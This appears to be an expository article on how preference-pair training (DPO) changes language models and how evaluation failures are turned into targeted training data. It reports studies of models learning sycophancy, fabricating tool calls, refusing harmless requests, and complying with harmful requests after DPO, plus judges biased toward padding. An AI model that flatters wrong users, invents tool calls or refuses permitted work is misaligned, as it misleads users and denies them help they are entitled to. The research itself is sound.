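# From Evaluation Failures to Targeted Preference Data in Language Model Alignment

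## How preference pairs change a model

Preference training adjusts a language model using preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen (the better) and the other as rejected (the worse). Training on many pairs makes responses like the chosen ones more probable relative to responses like the rejected ones. Developers use this method to instil general qualities such as helpfulness. They also use it to correct mistakes that a model keeps making in tests, by building pairs around those mistakes and training on them.

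### The making of a chat model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability based on the text before it. Turning this predictor into a chat assistant takes several rounds of training. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and intermediate models along with the finished ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages that produce a base model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text. Midtraining continues on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and a short third stage trains the model to handle long documents. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not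 reliably behave as an assistant.

Post-training gives the model its behaviour in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. It then trains on preference pairs, each made up of a chosen and a rejected response. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes its own answers, which are scored by a check such as a maths verifier or a set of code tests, and training reinforces whatever scored well. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the base stages took about 47 days and all of post-training about 9, so a fault that post-training can fix takes much less time to fix there.

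Developers find a model's faults by evaluating it. An evaluation output consists of the prompt, the model's response and a grade. The grade may come from an answer key, a program, a person, or an LLM judge, which is another language model instructed to score responses. For example, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give way to a user who is wrong. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in it answered correctly, then objected to the correct answer in eleven wordings, some mild and some forceful. A response that switched to a wrong answer got the grade "sycophantic", and a model's score was the share of its responses with that grade.

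A failed output supplies at most half of a preference pair, since someone still has to provide the better response. Here is a complete pair, invented for illustration, whose purpose is to teach accuracy:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | When did the Eiffel Tower open to the public? |
| Chosen | The Eiffel Tower opened to the public on 15 May 1889, during the World's Fair in Paris. Workers had finished the iron structure about six weeks earlier, at the end of March. |
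| Rejected | The Eiffel Tower opened to the public in 1887. |

Construction began in 1887, which makes the rejected answer a plausible mistake.

### From a comparison to a loss

To train on a pair, a developer needs a formula that converts "this response is better than that one" into a number to minimise. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choices between two options. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The model assumes that every response has a hidden quality score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring y⁺ depends on the difference between the two scores:

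P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that the model assumes preferences are consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C, but real preferences are sometimes circular.

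Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of using comparisons, has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that learns r from the pairs. They then train the language model to produce responses that get high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model from before this training, normally the SFT model. A number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty.

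Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the trained model gives to response y, and π₀(y|x) the probability under the reference model. The RLHF problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives

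r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is very hard to compute, because it sums over all possible responses. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), here for a single pair:

loss = −log σ( β · m )

m = [ log π(y⁺|x) − log π₀(y⁺|x) ] − [ log π(y⁻|x) − log π₀(y⁻|x) ]

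The margin, m, is how much more the trained model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. All logarithms are natural. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Its log-probability is therefore the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, which is typically a large negative number. DPO averages the loss over all pairs and adjusts the model's parameters to lower that average.

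Take a pair of paragraph-length responses, with β at 0.1. At the start the trained model and the reference model are identical.

| Quantity | At the start | After some training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen response | −120 | −118 |
| Log-probability of the rejected response | −100 | −104 |
| Margin m | 0 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| β · m | 0 | 0.6 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.437 |
| Gradient weight | 0.50 | 0.35 |

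The chosen response has become about 7 times as probable as before, and the rejected one about 55 times less probable. The rejected response is still more than a million times as probable as the chosen one, because its lead in log probability has only fallen from 20 to 14. The margin measures change from the reference model, so a falling loss does not guarantee that the model will now produce the chosen response. A margin of 6 can even arise while both probabilities fall, an effect that *Rethinking DPO* (2025) discusses.

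The last row of the table concerns the size of the next adjustment. For each pair, the gradient (the direction in which training moves the parameters) raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. DPO multiplies this gradient by β and by a weight, σ(−β · m). The weight is 0.5 when the margin is zero and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model still orders wrongly have more influence on the update. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight, the model's text could degenerate. The weight shrinks faster when β is larger. At β = 0.1 it drops below 0.05 only once the margin reaches about 30, while at β = 0.5 a margin of about 6 is enough.

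### What the loss leaves out

The loss in this formula depends only on which response was chosen and on four log-probabilities, so it doesn't include the reason for the preference. In the Eiffel Tower pair, the chosen response has the right year, but it is also more than three times as long, gives a full date instead of only a year, and adds a detail that nobody asked for. A human reader knows that the year is the reason for the preference, but the loss would fall just as well if the model learned to prefer answers with two sentences.

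Accidental differences between the preferred and rejected answers do little harm if they vary from pair to pair, but they can do harm if they recur. Suppose a developer writes a thousand pairs to teach accuracy, and the correct answers are mostly longer because they were written with more care. The model can then lower the loss by becoming more accurate, by writing longer answers, or by doing some of each. Writing longer answers may well be easier to learn, because accuracy can require knowledge that the model lacks.

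Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out exactly how preference pairs change a simple class of model, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features (correctness, length, politeness and so on) plus a constant for each prompt. For such a model, DPO amounts to logistic regression on the differences in features between chosen and rejected responses. At the first training step, each feature's weight changes in proportion to the average difference in that feature. For example, in a set of 100 pairs, all the chosen responses and 10 of the rejected ones might be correct, while 80 chosen and 20 rejected responses run past fifty words. The average difference is then 0.9 for correctness and 0.6 for length, so the first step raises the weight on length by two-thirds as much as it raises the weight on correctness.

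A feature with no average difference can also gain weight if it varies together with one that matters. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't fix this, because a larger sample only estimates the same averages and correlations more precisely. The proofs apply to small updates of that simple model class, but Moya and colleagues saw the same pattern in a language model they trained to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the better hotel, while irrelevant details such as lobby size happened to correlate with quality in the training pairs. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data, 74% when the irrelevant details were unrelated to quality, and 64% when they were associated with the worse hotel.

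The follow-up paper *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) writes the margin as the sum of a core part, which reflects the real preference, and a spurious part. The margin of 6 in the worked example might consist of 5 from accuracy and 1 from length, or the reverse. The loss is 0.437 either way, so a developer watching the training curves could not tell the two cases apart.

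Such recurring differences are common in real preference data, partly because of how developers produce it cheaply. In one popular method, a large model writes every chosen response and a small model writes every rejected one. Dolci, the open post-training data of the Olmo 3 models, uses this method for 125,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs in its preference set. Another 125,000 come from a pool of 23 models with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and 10,000 are conversations of several turns. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) applied the large-and-small method to the prompts of an older Olmo preference set. When one pair of Qwen models wrote the responses, the chosen response was longer in 82% of cases, compared with 55% in the original set, which used many models and a judge. Training on data from single model pairs produced larger margins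 than training on the original data, but a small Olmo 2 model's benchmark scores rose by 4.8 points on average with the original set and fell by 0.1 with the single-pair sets.

Length was only part of the problem, because responses from two Olmo 2 models hardly differed in length and still made poor training data. On maths prompts, a simple classifier that used only formatting, such as bold type and hash signs, could separate chosen from rejected responses fairly well for one pair of models and perfectly for another. It is reasonable to infer that formatting contributed to the poor scores, but Curci and colleagues did not test this by removing the formatting and retraining.

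Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, found this problem in pairs meant to teach facts. They had trained a model on text about a collection of long articles and stories and wanted it to recall the content better, so they used reference answers as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. About two-thirds of the rejected answers were factually right and differed from the chosen ones only in style, such as length and wording. DPO with the original paper's settings lowered accuracy from 56.2% to 52.8%, and gentler settings left it about where it began. On a second test, about facts that change over time, 85% of the pairs differed only in style, and accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.738. When the researchers reversed the style-only pairs and weighted them to cancel the stylistic signal, accuracy on that test rose to 0.982. The model had already stored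 the facts, but ordinary DPO had made correct answers less likely because of their style.

Preference pairs can improve a model even when the chosen answer is wrong. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built maths pairs in all four combinations of right and wrong final answers. Training on any of the four raised the model's score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The usual pairing, with a right answer chosen over a wrong one, did best, but by too little for correctness to account for most of the gain. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the quality of the reasoning steps.

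The recurring difference may even be impossible for a reader to find in any single pair. Blank and colleagues found that the preference stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 12% to 32%. Yet a search of the whole preference set found only 11 conversations in which a user corrects a fact, and in none of them did the model give in to a user who was wrong. But the large model that wrote half of the chosen responses was 22.5 times as sycophantic on their test as the small model that wrote the matching rejected ones. Training on that half alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, while training on it with the chosen and rejected labels swapped gave 0.6%. This is hard to explain unless Olmo 3 learned the trait from the contrast between the two models' responses.

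Going back to a separate reward model would not avoid the problem, because reward models learn from the same comparisons. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* describes reward models that give high scores for wordiness or an agreeable tone because those features correlated with human preferences in the training data.

A developer who wants to correct one fault therefore has to express the reason for each preference through the choice of pairs, by building a set in which the regular difference between the two sides is that fault. A pair built for this purpose is a targeted pair. Anything else that regularly separates its two sides, such as length or style, is an unintended difference, which developers can reduce by, for instance, editing a single response instead of writing two. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), a study of models that invent calls to software tools,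 gives an example. When the necessary tool is missing, the chosen response honestly declines and the rejected one fabricates a call. When the tool is available, the chosen response uses it correctly and the rejected one can be a needless refusal, so that declining does not itself become the regular difference.

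## Turning evaluation outputs into a list of named failures

To build a targeted preference pair, someone has to be able to state the fault it addresses in one sentence. A grade shows that a response failed but not how, so someone has to read the responses, note what went wrong, and group the notes into a short list of recurring faults. People who build products on language models call this error analysis. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, call it the most important evaluation activity because it shows a team which tests are worth writing.

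### Reading and coding the responses

Developers first divide the prompts at random into a diagnosis set and a held-out set, with near-identical prompts kept in the same set. They use only the diagnosis set to read responses, count failures and build training pairs. They save the held-out set for testing the repaired model, because a description written to fit certain responses will look accurate on those same responses.

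The reader then takes a random sample of bad responses and another of good ones for comparison. If 60% of the bad responses contain bulleted lists but so do 60% of the good ones, lists don't distinguish the two groups. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 2 of the AI Evals Course* (Bakshi, 2025) records Husain and Shankar's advice to read at least 100 varied outputs. A fault present in 3% of responses has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 100 random ones (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). For a fault present in 1%, the chance is only 63%, so rare but serious faults need a bigger sample or a deliberate search.

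The reader writes a free-form note on each bad response, a step social scientists call open coding. In the next step, axial coding, the reader merges the notes into a smaller set of categories. The notes and codes below are invented for illustration.

| Notes on single responses | Merged code |
|---|---|
| "Gives a publication year for an obscure novel, wrong"; "exact population for a tiny village, no source" | States a specific fact that is false, with no sign of doubt |
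| "Two paragraphs before the answer starts"; "repeats its own points at the end" | Adds text that does not help to answer the question |
| "Won't say how to kill a stuck Python process" | Declines a harmless request that contains an alarming word |

A usable code describes something a grader can check by reading the prompt and the response. "Careless" is too vague to check, and "lacks the knowledge" is a guess about the cause, which a grader can't determine from the response alone.

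In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) warns against writing failure categories before looking at any data, and against asking a language model to invent them. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) provides good support for the first warning. In its experiment, a panel of four language models labelled errors in the TRAIL dataset using either TRAIL's 20 hand-written categories or codes that a language model had derived from observed failures. The panel's labels were closer to those of four human experts when it used the derived codes, with a Cohen's kappa (explained below) of 0.682, against 0.516 for the hand-written categories. The experiment doesn't settle the second warning, because nobody in it derived codes by hand from the same failures.

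Other researchers have also used models for much of the reading. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a language model to sort errors into nested categories by the missing skill. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), five models from different developers coded the outputs of research agents, and several rounds of merging reduced the codes to 51 concepts. That is too many for repairing a model, because each concept needs its own training pairs and test, though it may suit a survey of everything that goes wrong.

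### Checking that two graders agree

A code is only useful if different people apply it to the same responses. Two graders therefore label the same sample independently, and the developer measures how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead: if 90% of responses have no fault, two graders who each label 10% at random will still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

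Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A common scale treats 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial agreement.

*TeXFix-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing faulty document source files, gives an example of poor agreement. Two annotators labelled 168 faults in their own words, without a shared list of codes. After the researchers mapped both sets of labels onto 18 categories, the annotators agreed on 41% of the faults, compared with 11% expected by chance. Kappa was (0.41 − 0.11) / 0.89, or 0.34. Agreement was low mainly because one annotator had used 22 broad labels and the other 120 narrow ones, and merging the labels later could not recover the lost agreement.

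*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) studied 705 problems that users had reported with open-source models, and settled its codes before labelling the full set. Two annotators coded a random 20% of the reports, merged their codes, and tested the result on fresh reports until it needed no further changes. Two annotators then labelled every report, agreeing with a kappa above 0.92. Reports of malfunctioning software are probably easier to classify than faults of honesty or tone, so a team that codes chat responses should expect lower agreement.

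Agreement between annotators also tends to fall as codes become finer. In *Coherence Collapse* (2026), a second annotator labelled 100 coding-agent failures, and kappa fell from 0.80 for the broadest categories to 0.71 and then 0.68 for narrower ones. A code is worth splitting only when the two halves would need different preference pairs.

Judges can agree that a response is wrong but disagree about why. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) had a language model sort other models' failures into categories, then compared its labels with those of other models and of native speakers of eleven languages. Kappa was between 0.854 and 0.932 on whether a response was correct, but between 0.049 and 0.348 on whether a failure belonged to one particular category. Two people who labelled 121 of the cases reached a kappa of 0.659 with each other, so the category was usable, but neither exceeded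 0.094 with the model. Before using an LLM judge to label thousands of responses, a developer should therefore compare its labels with people's for each category.

The same study found that half of all failures fitted more than one category. The labelling procedure tested for the categories in a fixed order and kept the first match, so swapping two of the tests changed which failure was most common for eleven of the twelve models. Allowing a response to belong to several categories, and counting each category separately, avoids this problem.

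### Why the average hides the pattern

Once the codes are stable, the developer counts each fault by type of prompt, because an overall rate can hide large differences between types. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *EvalTree* that GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of MATH questions that involved counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% of those that involved geometry with trigonometry. MATH is a benchmark of competition problems that usually yields a single score. In *TIDE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with the newer GPT-5.4 on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic. Overall accuracy differed by 0.7 points, but GPT-5.4 scored 41.2 points lower on computation with large numbers.

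Fault rates in small groups of prompts also vary by chance. Suppose that 48 of the 400 diagnosis prompts, or 12%, produce a certain fault. The developer sorts the prompts separately by topic, length and form of request, each time into ten groups of 40, which makes 30 slices. The slices average 4.8 faults each, but the one containing questions about medication has 14.

If medication questions were no worse than the rest, each of the 40 prompts would have a 12% chance of producing the fault. The probability of 14 or more faults is then a sum of binomial terms:

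P = Σ C(40, k) · 0.12ᵏ · 0.88⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 40, ≈ 0.00014

That probability is about 1 in 7,000. But the developer picked the most striking of 30 slices, so the relevant probability is that at least one of the 30 would look this bad by chance. The Bonferroni correction gives an upper limit by multiplying the single-slice probability by the number of slices, which gives 30 × 0.00014 ≈ 0.004. The excess of faults on medication questions is therefore very unlikely to be luck.

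| Faults in a slice of 40 | Probability of at least that many | Expected number of such slices among 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.044 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 0.0019 | 0.06 |
| 13 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| 14 | 0.00014 | 0.004 |

A slice with 9 faults would be statistically significant in an ordinary test at the 5% level, even though about one slice in 30 would have that many by chance. With the correction, a slice needs 13 faults to be significant. The 30 has to include every slice the developer looked at, even those that seemed too uninteresting to record.

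The test shows that the slice is worse than average but gives only a rough idea of how much worse. With 14 faults in 40, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly 21% to 52%. The observed 35% is also likely to be too high, because the developer chose this slice for its high count. The held-out medication questions will give a less biased estimate.

### EvalTree

Sorting prompts by hand finds only the weak slices that somebody thought to look at. EvalTree builds the slices automatically, given a benchmark with a reference answer for each question and a grade for each response. It arranges the questions into a tree in four stages.

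1. Capability annotation: a language model (GPT-4o mini in the experiments) reads each question with its reference answer and writes a phrase for the skill required, leaving out the details of the question.
2. Embedding: a second model converts each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings lie close together.
3. Recursive clustering: an algorithm called K-means divides the questions into groups of nearby points. The program tries every number of groups from 2 to 10 and keeps the division whose groups are tightest and best separated. It then divides each group in the same way, and so on down to single questions.
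4. Node descriptions: starting from the single questions, a language model summarises the phrases of each group's subgroups into one phrase for the group.

Each group is a node of the tree, and its subgroups are that node's children. The program now uses the tested model's grades for the first time, to calculate accuracy at every node. It then runs a binomial test at each node, like the one for the medication questions, to see whether accuracy is significantly below a threshold the user sets.

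It then searches the tree from the top down. With the default settings, it extracts a node if the node has at least 5 questions, its accuracy is significantly below the threshold, and every child with at least 20 questions also has accuracy significantly below it. After extracting a node, the program skips everything beneath it, so the reported weaknesses never overlap. If a node fails any condition, the search moves on to its children. The condition about children keeps descriptions from being too broad. For example, a model may score badly on algebra only because it is weak at abstract algebra, while its basic arithmetic is fine. Reporting "algebra" would be misleading, so the search continues down to the weak part.

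The binomial tests are not corrected for multiple comparisons, although a tree built on thousands of questions contains many nodes. Zeng and colleagues leave users to account for this when they choose the threshold. The risk of a false positive is greatest in small nodes. At an accuracy threshold of 40%, a node with only six questions, all answered wrongly, passes a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, since 0.6⁶ is 0.047.

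The EvalTree paper compares its method with two older ones, TextDiff and QualEval. TextDiff shows a language model 50 questions that the tested model failed and 50 that it got right, asks for 20 possible weaknesses, and keeps those on which the tested model scores lowest. QualEval has a language model draw up a flat list of 20 skills for the whole benchmark and assigns each question to two of them. On MATH and on 10,000 real chatbot requests, the tested model scored lower on fresh questions about the weaknesses EvalTree reported than on fresh questions about those reported by either of the other methods.

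That comparison can't show whether a method missed anything, because nobody knows a real model's full list of weaknesses. So Zeng and colleagues also simulated a model with ten weaknesses they chose, generating grades in which questions that touched on those weaknesses were more likely to be marked wrong. The results below are from one such test on MATH, in which each method reported ten weaknesses.

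| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 (combined score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Precision measures the extent to which the reported weaknesses cover only affected questions, and recall measures how many of the affected questions they cover. The older methods had high recall because they reported broad weaknesses. One of the planted weaknesses was the use of Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients. EvalTree named the formulas, while TextDiff reported trouble with polynomials and their roots in general.

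The most important result for repair is that training data aimed at a model's weaknesses improved it more than generic data did. EvalTree found nine weaknesses in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MATH, and GPT-4o mini wrote 128 new questions aimed at them, with solutions. Fine-tuning on these raised the model's accuracy from 48.7% to 52.4%, averaged over five runs. This was 2.5 times the gain from the same number of questions written from a generic description of mathematical reasoning. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2024) had earlier found in *AutoDetect* that fine-tuning models on about 1,000 questions from a search for their weak points worked better than using untargeted data. The gains were mostly smaller for the strongest model they trained, Llama 3 70B.

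Both studies used ordinary fine-tuning data, with no rejected responses. Their results suggest that knowing which prompts to collect is useful, but they do not show how much preference pairs on those prompts would add.

EvalTree also can't supply the rejected response in a preference pair, because it doesn't analyze the errors in responses. A weakness in trigonometric geometry could come from arithmetic errors, misread questions or invented theorems, and each would need different pairs. The tree is useful for choosing which skills to collect prompts for, but deciding how the chosen and rejected responses should differ requires the codes from reading the responses.

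### Splitting by results instead of wording

EvalTree groups questions with similar skill descriptions, but a model may not tend to get those questions wrong together. TIDE, published in October 2026, uses the scores to build the tree. At each node, a language model proposes ten ways to divide the questions, without seeing any responses, and sorts the questions each way. The program keeps the division that best separates high scores from low ones.

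For a single model, the measure is how much the division reduces the variance of scores within groups. When every response either has the fault or doesn't, a group with fault rate p has variance p(1 − p). In the worked example, the variance across all 400 prompts is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. Separating the 40 medication questions (35% fault rate) from the other 360 prompts (9.4%) lowers the weighted average variance to 0.0997, a reduction of 0.0059. A division unrelated to the fault would barely reduce it. When several models have been graded, the measure is also higher for divisions that widen the differences between the models' averages. TIDE penalizes uneven divisions and by default rejects any with a group of fewer than 100 questions, so it would not have isolated the medication questions in this small set.

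Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 3,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. They built the trees on one half of the questions and checked whether the weak slices kept the same ranking, from worst to least bad, on the other half. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the rank correlation for TIDE was between 0.90 and 0.96 across five models. For EvalTree it ranged from −0.87 to 0.42, which suggests that many of its slices there looked weak on the first half only by chance. EvalTree did better on DROP, with correlations from 0.50 to 1.00.

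A further test replaced parts of TIDE to see which mattered. Choosing at random among the proposed divisions lowered the rank correlation only from 0.94 to 0.93. However, the weak slices were then only 1.5 points below the model's overall accuracy, compared with 13.6 points for the full method. Removing the penalty for lopsided divisions cut the correlation to 0.55. The grades therefore help find deep weaknesses, while stable rankings seem to depend more on avoiding very uneven groups. All these benchmarks have questions with definite answers, and Chen and colleagues have not tested TIDE on open-ended responses, where faults such as padding occur.

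### When the grades are wrong

All of these methods rely on the grades being correct. If the grader has a consistent bias, that bias will show up as a pattern in the model's failures or hide a real pattern.

Length bias is a known risk with LLM judges, but a judge that picks longer answers may be rewarding completeness. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used two sets of response pairs to distinguish the two. In 50 expansion pairs, the longer response was a rewrite of the shorter one, intended to add elaboration but no new facts (178 versus 64 words on average), so a fair judge should call a tie. In 25 truncation pairs, the shorter response was the full answer cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one was better. The preference score below is the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter.

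| Judge | Preference for the longer response (expansion pairs) | Correct choices (truncation pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

All five judges could recognise a complete answer, but three also favoured longer answers when the extra text added nothing. With only 50 pairs, the scores for GPT-4o and Claude are hard to distinguish from zero. In 16 pairs, the "expansion" was shorter than the original, and Soumik scored those by actual length. Asking the judges to reason step by step didn't remove the preference for length, and it raised GPT-4o's score from −0.04 to +0.26.

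These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and their differences suggest that any new judge needs its own test. Building a few dozen such pairs from a model's own outputs takes little work. An untested judge that favors padding will give padded responses high scores, so verbosity will be missing from the list of failures. It may also mark short, correct answers as incomplete.

People's votes can mislead as well. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two models' responses to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Zeng and colleagues ran EvalTree on these votes and found a node, described as inclusive and ethical communication, where GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below small models such as Alpaca 13B. An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of the prompts at this node as toxic, compared with 4.7% across the whole site. When only one of the two responses was toxic, voters at this node preferred it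 87% of the time. The other response was often a refusal. A developer who read the ranking as a weakness in the stronger models would have built pairs that teach the model to comply with toxic requests.

The test questions or the scoring may also be at fault. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* traced much of an apparent bias against weak models to a defect in the benchmark. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) found that an LLM judge's success rate for attacks on AI agents differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from the rate when the actions were executed. Before a fault goes on the list, someone should reread a sample of the responses behind it and confirm that the responses, not the grades or the questions, are wrong.

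### Ranking the failures

The confirmed list is usually longer than a team can repair at once. A team can rank the faults simply by multiplying how often each one occurs in real use by how much harm one occurrence does. Evaluation sets can't supply that frequency because they often contain a much higher share of some prompts than users send. Medication questions make up 10% of the 400 diagnosis prompts, but they might be 1% of actual conversations. If 30% of those medication conversations contain a confident false statement, the fault occurs in 3 of every 1,000 conversations.

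| Failure pattern | Cases per 1,000 conversations | Harm per case | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident false statement about medication | 3 | 100 | 300 |
| Padding | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Refusal of a harmless request | 20 | 5 | 100 |

The numbers in the table are invented. In practice, the harm scores are a matter of judgement, and a team should agree on them before it sees the counts, so that nobody adjusts them to favour a fault that looks easy to fix. The order of the faults can depend heavily on these scores. For example, if the medication errors had a harm score of 50 instead of 100, padding would come first.

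## Finding the cause of a failure and deciding whether pairs can correct it

The same fault can have different causes, and training on preference pairs corrects only some of them. A model that gives the wrong dose for a medicine may never have learned the right one, or may produce it only some of the time. It may answer well under a different system prompt, the instructions a developer places before each conversation. Earlier preference training may also have introduced the fault. A developer can test for each of these causes before building any pairs.

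### A sequence of tests

1. Sample about 100 responses to each failing prompt at the model's usual settings and count the good ones. If some are good, the model has the ability, and training on pairs can make such responses more frequent.
2. Whatever the first count was, sample again with a system prompt that asks for the right behaviour. If the fault disappears, training may be unnecessary.
3. If neither round produces a good response, assume that the model lacks the ability or the knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning, access to a reference source, or a more modest target such as admitting doubt will probably work better than pairs that favour the correct answer.
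4. Run the same prompts on the checkpoints, the copies of the model saved after each training stage. If the fault first appears after preference training, audit the existing pairs before making new ones.

Whether pairs can correct a failure can differ from prompt to prompt. Of the 14 medication questions that failed in the earlier example, nine might get a correct answer in 10 to 60 of 100 samples, and five might get none. The nine are good candidates for pairs that favour the correct answer. For the other five, such pairs would train the model to state doses it hasn't learned, which may make it more likely to guess on other questions.

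A count of zero in 100 samples means the good behaviour is rare, though not necessarily absent. Rarity matters because DPO changes the relative odds of responses. If training gives every good response the same margin m over every bad one, the odds of a good response grow by a factor of eᵐ.

| Good responses before training | Margin needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 |
| 1% | 6.8 |
| 0.1% | 9.1 |
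| One in a million | 16.0 |

A larger margin requires a larger change to the model, which is more likely to disturb other behaviour. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Anatomy of Post-Training* when they taught a model odd traits, such as bringing goblins into its explanations. For traits that the SFT model hardly ever showed, DPO worked only with a lower β and a higher learning rate, which damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers avoided this damage by first rewriting about 5% of the SFT responses to show the trait.

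The system prompt test can reveal an ability that ordinary sampling misses. For example, a model that never admits doubt by default may do so readily when told to. The developer should also try the new prompt on questions the model already answers well, because an instruction to admit doubt can make it hedge about things it knows. Even a prompt that works may not be enough, because it takes up space in every conversation and doesn't help customers who write their own system prompts.

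### Auditing the existing pairs

The simplest audit counts how often a trait appears in the chosen and rejected responses. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train reward models. Only pairs in which exactly one response has the trait are informative. If the trait were unrelated to the preference, annotators would choose the response with the trait about half the time. They chose the response with list-style formatting 65.5% of the time and the one with jargon 54.4%.

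Such a figure is more reliable when it comes from more informative pairs. With 400 of them, chance alone would give a share between about 45% and 55% in 95% of samples. But even a small imbalance can be harmful in a large dataset. On test pairs that differed mainly in jargon, reward models trained on this data disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. For list formatting they disagreed only about 15% of the time, because people often liked the lists too. So when a count shows that the data favours a trait, someone still has to decide whether it should.

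Counting works for traits that a program can detect. When a developer has seen a fault but can't easily describe it to a program, the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, can help. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used activations to trace a fault that appeared in Olmo 2 7B during DPO. The SFT model usually refused harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a request for false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words. After DPO it complied much more often, although both versions refused when the researchers removed the formatting instruction.

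Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts on which the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied. They fed both responses through the SFT model, averaged its activations over each response, and subtracted the refusal's average from the compliant response's average. They then averaged these differences over the prompts to get a probe, a direction in the activations that corresponds to the change in behaviour. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they calculated the chosen-minus-rejected difference in activations and ranked the pairs by how closely it matched the probe. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

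They confirmed the ranking by changing the data and repeating DPO from the SFT model.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap chosen and rejected in those pairs | 78% |
| Leave out the four worst of the 20 models that wrote responses | 84% |

Swapping the labels slightly lowered a maths score, while the other two changes did not. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients and $500 for an LLM judge. Those two methods did better when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs. *Concept Influence* (2026) helps explain why the cheaper method can work. It shows mathematically that simple probes approximate a more computationally demanding way of tracing behaviour to training data. In its tests, the probes were competitive and ran at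 about 20 times the speed.

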